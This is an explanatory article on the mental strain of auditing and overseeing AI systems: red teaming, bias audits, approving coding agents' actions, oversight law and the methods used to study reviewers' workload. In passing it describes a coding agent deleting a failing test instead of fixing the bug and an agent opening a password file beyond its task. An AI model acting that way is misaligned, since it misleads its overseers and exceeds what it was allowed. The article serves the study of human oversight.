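# Cognitive demands on people who audit or oversee AI systems

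## What auditing and overseeing AI asks of people

Organisations that build or use AI systems rely on auditors and overseers to check them. Auditors examine a system, usually for a limited period, to find and report failures or breaches of a standard. Overseers monitor a system in use and step in when something goes wrong. Both jobs consist largely of reading, comparing and judging, so how well people do them depends on how much they can attend to and keep in mind. Psychologists have studied those limits for decades in pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automation. Few researchers have studied professional AI auditors directly, and much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of people who oversee AI or from the older work on automation.

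### Four people at work

Before a company releases a chatbot, it may have people try to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of these testers, describes the job as anticipating harms, getting the model to produce them and documenting the replies. Anticipating a harm can mean taking on the outlook of someone who would cause it. For example, a tester may write in the coded language of white supremacists to find out whether the model will produce racist content. Technical training does not teach this, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testers on company staff have limited proficiency in linguistic, historical, legal or ethical matters. Testers also have no answer key. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues drew on their work at Microsoft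 to warn against confusing red teaming with benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which the tool selects people in one race or gender category, divided by the rate for the category with the highest rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the rates are 30% and 50%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.6. The federal four-fifths rule, which *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists among the established yardsticks,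 sets the warning threshold at 0.8.

Calculating the ratio for a hiring tool is easy, but it's harder to decide who counts as "selected" and to check whether the vendor's data describe the tool that employers actually use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists datasets, statistical categories, models, technical documentation and system logs among the things an external auditor examines. Even a good ratio doesn't show whether the decision about any one applicant was sound. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, a working group on hiring separated aggregate risks, such as long-term discrimination, from the risk of a bad decision about one applicant.

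In Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. The tutors looked for undesired behaviour by the assistant and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week, on top of teaching and marking. A statistics tutor will usually catch a wrong formula, but can much more easily overlook another kind of failure, a correct reply that gives the solution before the student has tried.

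The last of the four is a software developer working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code in many steps with little human direction. The agent stops at certain steps to ask the developer for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that checking the finished code does not replace this approval, because running a command or reading a password may leave no mark in the code. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid more or less attention to requests depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure, and several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. Repeated requests can also lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading closely. Approval is only part of the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent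 when they configure it and plan its task, and continue through checking the result.

The four jobs make different demands on the mind:

| | Notice | Remember | Compare | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tester | A harmful reply, even in polite or coded wording | Which phrasings failed, and at which turn the model gave way | The reply with company policy and with replies to near-identical prompts | Whether this is a failure, how serious, and whether to press on |
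| Hiring auditor | Missing data, tiny groups, oddly drawn categories | What each field means in each document | Selection rates across groups; documentation with logs | Whether a gap is real and the evidence supports a finding |
| Log reviewer | A bad reply in a mostly sound conversation | What the student asked several turns earlier | The reply with the right answer and with good teaching | Whether to flag it, and what a better reply would be |
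| Developer | A command that reaches beyond the task | The instructions and the agent's changes so far | The requested action with the plan | Whether to approve, refuse or look closer |

### In the loop and on the loop

The developer can block the agent's next step, while the tutor reads a conversation that has already ended. People in computer science and law often use "human in the loop" for both. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting such roles by the person's causal effect on the output. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default without them, but they can prevent, change or override its output. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

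A developer is "in the loop" when an agent waits for their approval before every command, and "on the loop" when the agent runs freely while they watch and can stop it. Looking away matters more on the loop because the agent's errors get through, whereas looking away from an approval prompt only delays the work.

The label applies to a decision, not a whole system. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a self-driving car needs its driver to confirm lane changes (in the loop) but picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for any driver to correct, so a person can only adjust the settings beforehand.

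That example brings in timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop oversight:

- Real-time oversight: the person can intervene before an output takes effect. Elapsed time is not the test. If a firm holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, that still counts as real-time.
- After-the-fact oversight: the person reviews logs every day or week, say, and corrects the system's future behaviour. The tutors worked this way.
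- Advance oversight: the person sets limits before the system acts, such as a list of commands an agent may run unasked, and revises them in the light of experience.

Baum and Laux suggest that advance oversight may remain workable for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for the other two modes. But it is a different mental task, because the person has to imagine cases instead of inspecting them. The scheme covers systems in operation and excludes design and after-the-fact auditing, so the chatbot tester and the hiring auditor fall mostly outside it. The boundary is not strict, however, because Baum and Laux include a weekly audit of a running system among their examples of after-the-fact oversight.

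Moving a person from "in the loop" to "on the loop" does not lighten their work. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that automation often makes the remaining human role harder while giving the person less practice at it. Someone on the loop has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. But being in the loop does not guarantee oversight either, because a person who must click "approve" and does so without judging provides none. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and well placed to monitor the system consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk.

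One person can hold both roles, as the developer does, but loses some critical distance by doing so. Using a system for a long time can also reduce that distance. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she perceives danger in its terms, even when she overrules it.

A common remedy is to divide oversight among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist works from a scan and the designer from months of aggregate figures, so the work strains them in different ways.

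### Terms for mental effort

Working memory lets a person hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. A hiring auditor uses it when she reads in a manual that "selected" means "invited to interview", then checks whether the figures in a spreadsheet follow that definition. A phone call in between can make her forget the definition.

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention. A tester thirty turns into a conversation has a high cognitive load because she has to track the concessions she has already gotten from the chatbot, recall the exceptions in the company's policy and compose the next message at the same time.

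A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Suppose an auditor believes that a hiring model cannot take ethnicity into account because its input has no ethnicity field. She will predict that changing an applicant's name will not change the score, and she may not test it. If she skips the test and the model does infer ethnicity from names, she will miss this because her mental model was wrong.

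Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what is likely to come next. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. An auditor stepping through a trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent did, has situation awareness at step 40 if she knows that the agent has just opened a file of passwords, that the task gave it no reason to, and that the next network command could send the passwords elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues treat situation awareness as a requirement for handover, because a person who takes control when an AI system fails must already know enough about the situation to do so safely.

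Cognitive load has two sources, which need different remedies. The distinction comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials are so hard to learn from. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and grows with the number of elements a person must consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented.

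A bias audit might cover two sexes and seven ethnic categories, which makes fourteen combined groups. Comparing the selection rates of these groups is intrinsic load. If the vendor supplies the rates in two documents that list the groups in different orders, the auditor also has to match figures across the documents, which is extraneous load. A single sorted table would remove the need for matching, but the auditor would still have to compare fourteen rates. That comparison gets easier only if someone divides the task or the auditor gains enough experience to see several elements as one familiar pattern.

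An AI agent's trace may run to thousands of steps, and it can be hard to tell whether that is because the agent did a great deal or because the software logged every trivial step in full. Which steps are trivial depends on the failure the auditor is looking for, and she may not yet know what that failure is.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer who thinks clearly and understands the system will still fail if the stop button is broken. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

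The overseer must understand well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access. The overseer must also be able to change the outcome (causal power), and options that only seem to work do not count. A factory robot may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking may be enough.

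Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues describe a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. They consider this oversight ineffective because of the job rather than a defect in the person. Lastly, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the work well. A racist who oversees an admissions system could have all the knowledge, power and concentration required and use them to do harm.

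Sterz and colleagues analyse moral responsibility as a combination of knowledge, power and self-control. An organisation therefore cannot make someone responsible for an AI system merely by putting their name on a form. If there are more logs than anyone could read, the person lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires.

The conditions also help explain how strain affects oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, exhaustion can damage knowledge, self-control and intentions, while time pressure reduces knowledge and, in extreme cases, power, such as when a person has only a split second to override the system. They inferred these links rather than measuring them, and they say that many need empirical research. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting.

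One experiment suggests that the conditions are linked. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice in overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people felt, not how well they performed, but it fits the idea that an overseer without real power also understands the situation less well.

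### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this into law. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a class that includes many used in hiring and education. It obliges the provider, normally the developer, to supply the system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they are:

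- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

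For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Sterz and colleagues found that the five abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act cover knowledge, power and self-control, but that little in them corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also thought the list uneven, because a stop button is concrete while "understanding" could mean almost anything, and because automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that matter. Article 14 does not mention workload, fatigue or the volume of material, any of which could leave an overseer unable to do what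 the list describes.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, postponed them without changing the article's wording. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

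Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updates, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for testing whether a person can effectively oversee their system.

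## How researchers study the mental strain

Testing whether a person can oversee a system requires finding where their attention, memory or understanding fails. Researchers can't observe these limits directly, so they ask people about their work, watch them do it, or measure something that changes with effort, such as eye movements or response times.

The most useful study would interview and observe professional AI auditors to learn what they find cognitively difficult, such as how they follow reasoning unlike their own or how much of a complex system they can keep in mind. Nobody appears to have published one by December 2026. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted how little empirical research existed on the psychological effects of red teaming, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* called for more a few months later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes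 most research on overseers as either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks, and Faas and colleagues call overseers' experience of their work underexplored. Anyone studying the strain on auditors therefore has to rely on interviews about auditing in general, research sessions in which people audit a model, and measurement techniques that psychologists developed for other jobs.

### What auditors have told interviewers

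In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions but can change their order and follow up on unexpected answers. This format suits a young profession because the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which difficulties matter.

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, in 27 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. The researchers also catalogued 390 audit tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them.

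The researchers mainly asked auditors about tools, obstacles, unmet needs and cost. Two questions came close to mental strain: what the most difficult aspects of the audit had been, and what "pain points" the auditor had met when using the tools. Auditors could have described exhaustion or confusion in response to either question, but no question mentioned attention, memory or mental effort.

Some of the answers are still relevant to mental strain. A government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", what the columns mean and whether it makes sense to join them. Others said datasets had become too large to analyse by hand. Yet among the 390 tools, the researchers found none designed to help AI auditors manage or process data.

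The 90% is one person's estimate, and it refers to work rather than mental effort. Finding out what a column means might take a week of waiting for the vendor to reply or an hour of intense concentration, and an interviewer would have had to ask which it was.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people from 23 private-sector organisations in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. The interviews took about 45 minutes and covered seven areas, none of which was cognition: the scope and planning of audits, the motives for them, activities and outcomes, the people involved, ethical concepts, organisational and technical challenges, and recommendations.

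These auditors described ambiguous regulations, uncertainty about which thresholds should trigger a warning, and friction between data scientists and compliance staff. Many had no specific measure of a successful audit, and some had never thought about the question. Without one, an auditor has to decide for herself when she has looked hard enough. That could well be tiring, but the interview script did not cover how it affects concentration or judgement.

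Schiff and colleagues conducted their interviews between April and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so their interviewees had little reason to discuss long chatbot conversations and even less to discuss agents' traces.

Later interviews have focused more directly on the people who test generative AI. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed red teamers at companies and universities. Interviews in the main study averaged 46 minutes. The researchers asked, among other things, how employers protect testers' mental health when they encounter harmful content. That question concerns distress rather than cognitive load. A violent threat can be upsetting to read but very easy to classify, while slightly wrong medical advice may take half an hour to judge without upsetting anyone.

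The main weakness of interviews is that people cannot report failures they never noticed, and better questions would not change that. If a hiring auditor misreads the vendor's definition of "selected", calculates every ratio from the wrong column, and is never told, she will remember the audit as an easy one. Interviewers also hear only from people who agree to talk. Schiff and colleagues contacted 100 auditors and interviewed 34. If some of the others were too busy to reply, the study may have missed the people under the greatest strain.

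### From transcripts to themes

Twenty-seven interviews of 45 minutes would produce about 180,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. Researchers commonly use thematic analysis to condense such material. They read the transcripts, attach a short label (a code) to each relevant passage, compare passages that share a code, and group related codes into themes.

Researchers can develop the codes from the transcripts or draw up a list beforehand. Ojewale and colleagues developed theirs from the interviews. Schiff and colleagues began with codes based on their research questions, their interview script and earlier literature, then revised the list as they read, ending with 96 codes. Two researchers tried out the codes together before dividing the interviews between them at random, which matters because two people can easily interpret the same complaint differently.

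The themes researchers report also depend on what they are looking for. Ojewale and colleagues rightly treat the remark about tables as evidence of a problem with data processing. A psychologist might code the same remark as extraneous load, since the auditor is spending effort on how the vendor arranged the data, and would then report a theme about the auditor's mind instead of her tools.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) examines auditors' thinking more closely than either of the 2024 interview studies. Its participants audited language models with a tool called AdaTest++, and the researchers studied the session logs and interviews. The lead author first coded the interview transcripts line by line, staying close to each participant's train of thought, and then combined the codes into broader themes. The researchers organised the findings by four stages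 in which people make sense of a model's behaviour: surprise, schema, hypotheses and assessment.

For example, an auditor sees a model label the sentence "My grandmother uses a wheelchair" as negative (surprise). She collects other sentences about disability that get the same label (schema), guesses that the model treats any mention of disability as negative (hypothesis), and writes new sentences to check (assessment). Separating the stages helps a researcher see where an auditor got stuck. Someone who never noticed the odd label needs different help from someone who noticed it but could not think of a test.

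Thematic analysis works well for finding out what kinds of difficulty exist but poorly for measuring them, because people mention a problem for many reasons besides its severity, such as being asked about it in the interview.

### Reconstructing a train of thought

Thinking aloud reduces reliance on memory. The participant says what she is thinking as she works, and the researcher says little except to remind her to keep talking. An auditor reading an agent's trace might say that opening a settings file seems fine and then, a few steps later, that she doesn't see why the agent needs the network. The recording preserves the order in which she noticed things and the suspicions she dropped, most of which she would have forgotten by the evening.

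The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did much to establish the think-aloud method in the 1980s, argued that voicing thoughts slows people down but mostly leaves their thinking unchanged. Asking people to explain their reasons is riskier, because it can make them reason differently. Auditing text adds another difficulty because reading and talking both rely on language. Participants may find a long trace harder to follow while talking than in silence, so the method can add to the load it is meant to reveal. It also misses judgements made too quickly to put into words, as when an experienced tester sees at once that a reply is evasive but can't say how she knew.

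Researchers can instead record the screen and have the participant comment on the recording afterwards. This lets her work undisturbed, but by then she knows how the case turned out and may describe her reasoning as more orderly than it was.

Cognitive task analysis is more systematic. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes it as a way of documenting the perception, attention, memory, judgement and decisions behind a task, usually by interviewing experts. In one well-known form, the critical decision method, the interview reconstructs a single hard case in several passes:

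1. The auditor tells the story of the case without interruption.
2. She and the researcher arrange the events on a timeline and mark each point where she made a decision or changed her mind.
3. At each point, the researcher asks what she saw, what she had expected to see and what else it could have meant.
4. The researcher varies the details, asking what she would have done if one cue had been missing, or what a beginner would have overlooked.

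Suppose an auditor caught a coding agent that had deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug. In an ordinary interview, she might say that she "checked the tests". On the third pass, she explains that the agent's final report listed 211 tests, and that she remembered 212 because she had written the number down at the start. The people who build her tools can use that detail, for instance by displaying both counts side by side.

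*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) tried applied cognitive task analysis to judge what kind of AI support would suit a task. The interviews gave detailed information about the work's complexity and uncertainties, the situation awareness it required, and the knowledge that nobody had written down. But the method concentrates on decision points and the parts of a job that demand the most thought, so it can overlook work that demands less thought but is still difficult.

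This is a serious gap for studies of auditing. Someone who reads 300 harmless replies in a row makes few memorable decisions, yet her attention may well slip. Hierarchical task analysis, which the workshop proceedings also describe, can help fill the gap because it maps the whole workflow, including the dull steps. Neither method reveals mistakes the auditor hasn't noticed. She will not offer a case she got wrong as an example of a hard one unless somebody has since shown her the mistake.

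### Watching people at work

In field observation, a researcher spends hours or weeks in the workplace and takes notes. This can reveal habits that workers no longer think to mention, such as keeping a private spreadsheet, always skipping a certain step, or taking a phone call in the middle of a comparison. It reveals much less about what workers are thinking, since someone who stares at a trace for two minutes may be working through a difficult step or thinking about something unrelated.

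Researchers may also struggle to gain access to workplaces. Schiff and colleagues let interviewees redact their transcripts, because the content might be sensitive for their organisations or clients. A company with that concern is unlikely to welcome a researcher who wants to watch its staff work and could see a client's data on the screen.

People also behave differently when they are watched. A developer who normally approves an agent's request in three seconds may read it to the end with a researcher beside her, so observation is likely to make oversight look more careful than it usually is. Some participants decline to be recorded. Four of the industry practitioners interviewed for *WeAudit* (2025), a study of a platform for auditing generative AI, opted out of audio recording, so the researchers had to rely on notes.

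A longer study gives people time to get used to the researchers. Faas and colleagues, for example, spent three months with their tutors. Researchers can also record the screen and leave the room. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) used screen recordings to study how AI-generated information influenced clinicians. The study noted which pieces of information each clinician saw and which treatments they finally chose, then compared this with what the clinicians said about the AI's influence. In one patient's case, the clinicians' accounts differed, but the study found a link between seeing the AI mention diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, and deciding to give them.

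A pattern in one case doesn't prove that the AI changed anyone's mind, since a clinician might have chosen diuretics anyway. But it gave the researchers a possible influence to investigate, which they could not have found by simply accepting each clinician's account. The participants were clinicians using AI rather than auditors, though an auditor who reads a machine's summary before the underlying log may be no better at saying how the summary affected her.

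### Scoring workload with the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that measures a person's sense of workload. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988, and researchers have since used it beyond aviation. After a task, the participant rates six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly.

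The participant then weights the six scales. For each of the fifteen possible pairs, she chooses the scale that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she chose it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15.

Here is how the score might work out for an auditor who has spent an afternoon reading traces before a deadline:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
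|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

Her workload score is 990/15 = 66. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, which here gives 305/6, or about 51. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the plain average even though this auditor never chose it as a source of her workload. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies calculated them the same way.

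Researchers have given the questionnaire to people who test AI. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that stereotypes target tried to make a language model produce harmful output in 45-minute sessions. They made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 turns of conversation each, and the researchers judged 52 of them successful. Effort received the highest average rating, 8.40, followed by mental demand at 7.00, performance at 6.50, frustration at 5.75, temporal demand at 5.45 and physical demand at 4.05. The study evidently used a shorter scale than the standard one, so these ratings are not comparable with the auditor's 70 for effort.

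The order of the ratings suggests that red teaming is hard mental work even in a short session, but the ratings don't show why. Participants may have worked hard because the model was unpredictable, because inventing attacks is difficult, or because they were reading stereotypes about people like themselves. To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary one at a time and compare the scores.

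Because the questionnaire comes after the task, it also reduces the whole session to one judgement. An auditor who was bored for two hours and overwhelmed for ten minutes may give a moderate rating that describes neither period. A low score can also reflect poor oversight. An overseer who approves everything without reading it could truthfully report little demand and little effort, and she may rate her performance as excellent if she never learns what she let through.

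### What eye movements can add

With an eye tracker, researchers can take measurements during the task without asking the person anything. Cameras record where she looks, how long her gaze rests on each point (a fixation), when it jumps to another (a saccade), how often she blinks and how wide her eyelids are open. These measurements are hard to interpret because several mental states can slow the eyes down.

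Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to tell two of these states apart. Disengagement means putting less mental effort into the task, as when the mind wanders during a long wait. Falling vigilance means becoming less able to stay alert over time. Long, uneventful shifts tend to produce both at once, but the remedies may differ. A break might restore vigilance, while a disengaged person might need more to do.

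Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Their display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all wobbled slightly throughout. Occasionally the autopilot made a significant change to one of them, which lasted three seconds. The volunteer had to compare the direction of this change with that of the previous one. For example, if altitude had risen and speed now rose, the autopilot was right, but if speed fell, it was wrong. The volunteers had to keep one fact in working memory while they watched for the next event.

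The researchers influenced disengagement by varying the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds, assuming that people disengage from a task when they have nothing to do. They studied vigilance by comparing earlier and later parts of the session. Short and long waits occurred throughout, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately.

Ficarella and colleagues made short waits much more common than long ones, following an exponential curve, to keep the chance of a change from rising as a wait went on. If all fifteen possible waits had been equally common, the chance of a change at the next possible moment would have risen from 1 in 15 at 8 seconds to 1 in 2 at 86 seconds. The volunteers could have learned that a change was due, and people respond faster when they know something is coming.

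The researchers analysed eye-tracking data only from the four seconds before each change. The screen showed only background wobble during that time, so if volunteers looked around, they did so on their own and not because something had caught their eye.

The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits. They explored the display less both after longer waits and late in the session, so reduced exploration alone could not show which state a person was in, but saccades, fixations, blinks and eyelid opening together could. Statistical classifiers trained on these features also predicted response times better than chance.

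That is promising, but "better than chance" is a low standard for a device that might decide when to relieve an overseer. The volunteers were few and young, and none was auditing an AI system. The response-time analysis also left out the changes that volunteers didn't respond to, about 10% of the total, and some of these may have been the most serious lapses.

Long fixations are even harder to interpret when people are reading. A long fixation on a display with four dials may well mean that the mind has wandered, but an auditor reading an agent's reasoning may linger on a sentence because it is important. Researchers would have to test the method on people reading traces before using it to judge their attention.

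### Review time and recorded behaviour

Review software can record how long a person spends on each item, so review time is easy to collect. Very short and very long times are the most informative. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word trace takes five minutes to read, so an overseer who approves it after 15 seconds cannot have read it all. She may still have made a sound decision if she knew which line to check.

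Changes in review time are ambiguous too. If an auditor's average falls from 90 seconds an item in the morning to 30 in the afternoon, she may be getting tired, or she may have learned what the failures look like. A long review can mean careful thought, confusion or a break. Researchers can narrow down the cause by planting items with known faults. If she speeds up and still catches the planted faults, she has probably become more skilled. If she starts to miss them, her accuracy is falling as she speeds up. Planted faults also reveal misses that the auditor couldn't report in an interview, but they have to resemble real failures closely enough that she doesn't learn to tell them apart.

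Logs are more useful when researchers compare them with what people say. The *WeAudit* researchers logged 2,249 interactions with the platform and compared them with 164 audit reports and 45 survey responses, in which people said which features they had used and found useful. A log can show that someone never opened a feature she later praised, and the survey may help explain why.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students from one university course audited generative AI both with and without the help of AI agents, then answered a survey about the experience. The researchers counted each student's successful attacks on the model and how many turns the student took. The results varied substantially between students. When people differ this much, researchers who compare two separate groups can mistake a difference in ability for an effect of the tool, so it helps to have each person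 work under both conditions.

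## Making sense of systems that do not reason as people do

When a model mislabels a sentence, an auditor has to guess why before she can decide what to test next. People constantly make guesses like this about one another and are fairly good at it, but the same habits work badly on a neural network, so a careful auditor has to keep correcting her first impression.

### How people predict behaviour

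The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes between reasons and causes in how people explain what others do. A reason is a belief or desire that leads someone to choose an action, as when a recruiter turns down an applicant because she thinks he lied about his degree. A cause produces behaviour without any choice, as when she misreads a date because she is tired. People also credit one another with lasting skills, so they assume that an accountant who can consolidate the books of six companies can add up a column of figures.

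These assumptions let people predict a lot from little evidence. A driving test takes less than an hour, but the licence lasts for decades, because someone who can turn left in one street can turn left in the next. In people, hard skills usually build on easier ones, and someone who understands a question rarely answers it differently when it is reworded.

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the network better at predicting text and then at producing replies that score well. The network's behaviour comes from the statistical patterns it has learned, and nothing in training makes those patterns match the skills that people have names for. A model can therefore solve a hard problem and fail an easier one that, for a person, would draw on the same skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that generative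 AI is difficult to oversee partly because it has abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, and these abilities do not work reliably.

A small hint can change a model's answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a hint that favoured a wrong option. Without the hint, the models got between 68% and 91% right. With it, they switched to the favoured option in 20% to 45% of trials, depending on the model. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and a human candidate might also defer to that. Another claimed that the model had answered the question before, and a human candidate would know whether that was true of her.

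In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model did on one question and judging how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' strengths did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions that people chose to give it, apparently because a run of good answers had made them trust it with questions it could not handle. The participants were not auditors, and an experienced auditor may generalise more cautiously, but she still has to generalise because no test covers every case.

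### A passed test that does not carry over

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a pet-care chatbot gives correct advice about poisons. She writes 129 two-option questions, such as "Which is poisonous to dogs, carrots or grapes?", and the chatbot answers them all correctly. She concludes that it has the facts. Some owners will add a sentence or two about their situation, but she sees no reason to repeat the questions with such additions, because a vet who knows that grapes are poisonous still knows it when a customer mentions the neighbours.

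Then a colleague asks the same question, but first writes, "I want to get rid of my neighbour's dog." The auditor expects the chatbot to answer "grapes" or refuse, because a vet would do one or the other, but it answers "carrots".

The chatbot is invented, but the numbers come from a real experiment. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to answer 129 two-option questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%), about the same as random guessing.

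Goel and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the network's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. Features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal, and together they reduced the network's attention to the correct option. When the researchers suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. The network evidently still had most of the information needed for the right answer but had failed to use it. The researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and newer models may behave differently.

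An auditor who thought of the chatbot as a person would draw the wrong conclusion whichever questions she saw. If she saw only the plain questions, she would conclude that it knew the facts reliably. If she saw only the others, she would conclude that it didn't know which foods are poisonous, and she might recommend more training on toxicology, which would not fix the problem. If she saw both sets, she might decide that the chatbot had lied to protect the dog. That explanation assumes a motive, and the drop in attention to one option is not enough to show that the chatbot planned to deceive.

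The auditor now has more to test. A dog owner might write that a neighbour has threatened to poison her dog, then ask which foods to keep out of the garden. Her message also mentions harm, and a wrong answer could kill the dog. If the auditor identifies four details of wording that might matter, and each can be present or absent, every question has 16 versions, so her 129 questions become 2,064. She still cannot be sure that she picked the right four details.

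### The extra mental work

An auditor of human decisions can usually work with one explanation at a time. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant over an unexplained gap in his CV, that explanation helps the auditor both judge the decision and predict the next one. An auditor of a hiring tool needs to understand how a person would reason from the CV to a rejection, to judge whether the decision is defensible, and also needs some idea of how the tool produced its score, to predict where it will fail. The tool may have given a low score because of the gap, the page layout or a phrase common among weak applicants in its training data.

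An explanation based on human reasoning comes to mind unprompted and feels complete. The auditor has to work out deliberately how the system might have reasoned differently, and keep that explanation in mind while she reads the CV, which also requires working memory. The claim that this strains auditors is based on what psychologists know about working memory, because the interview studies of auditors did not cover it.

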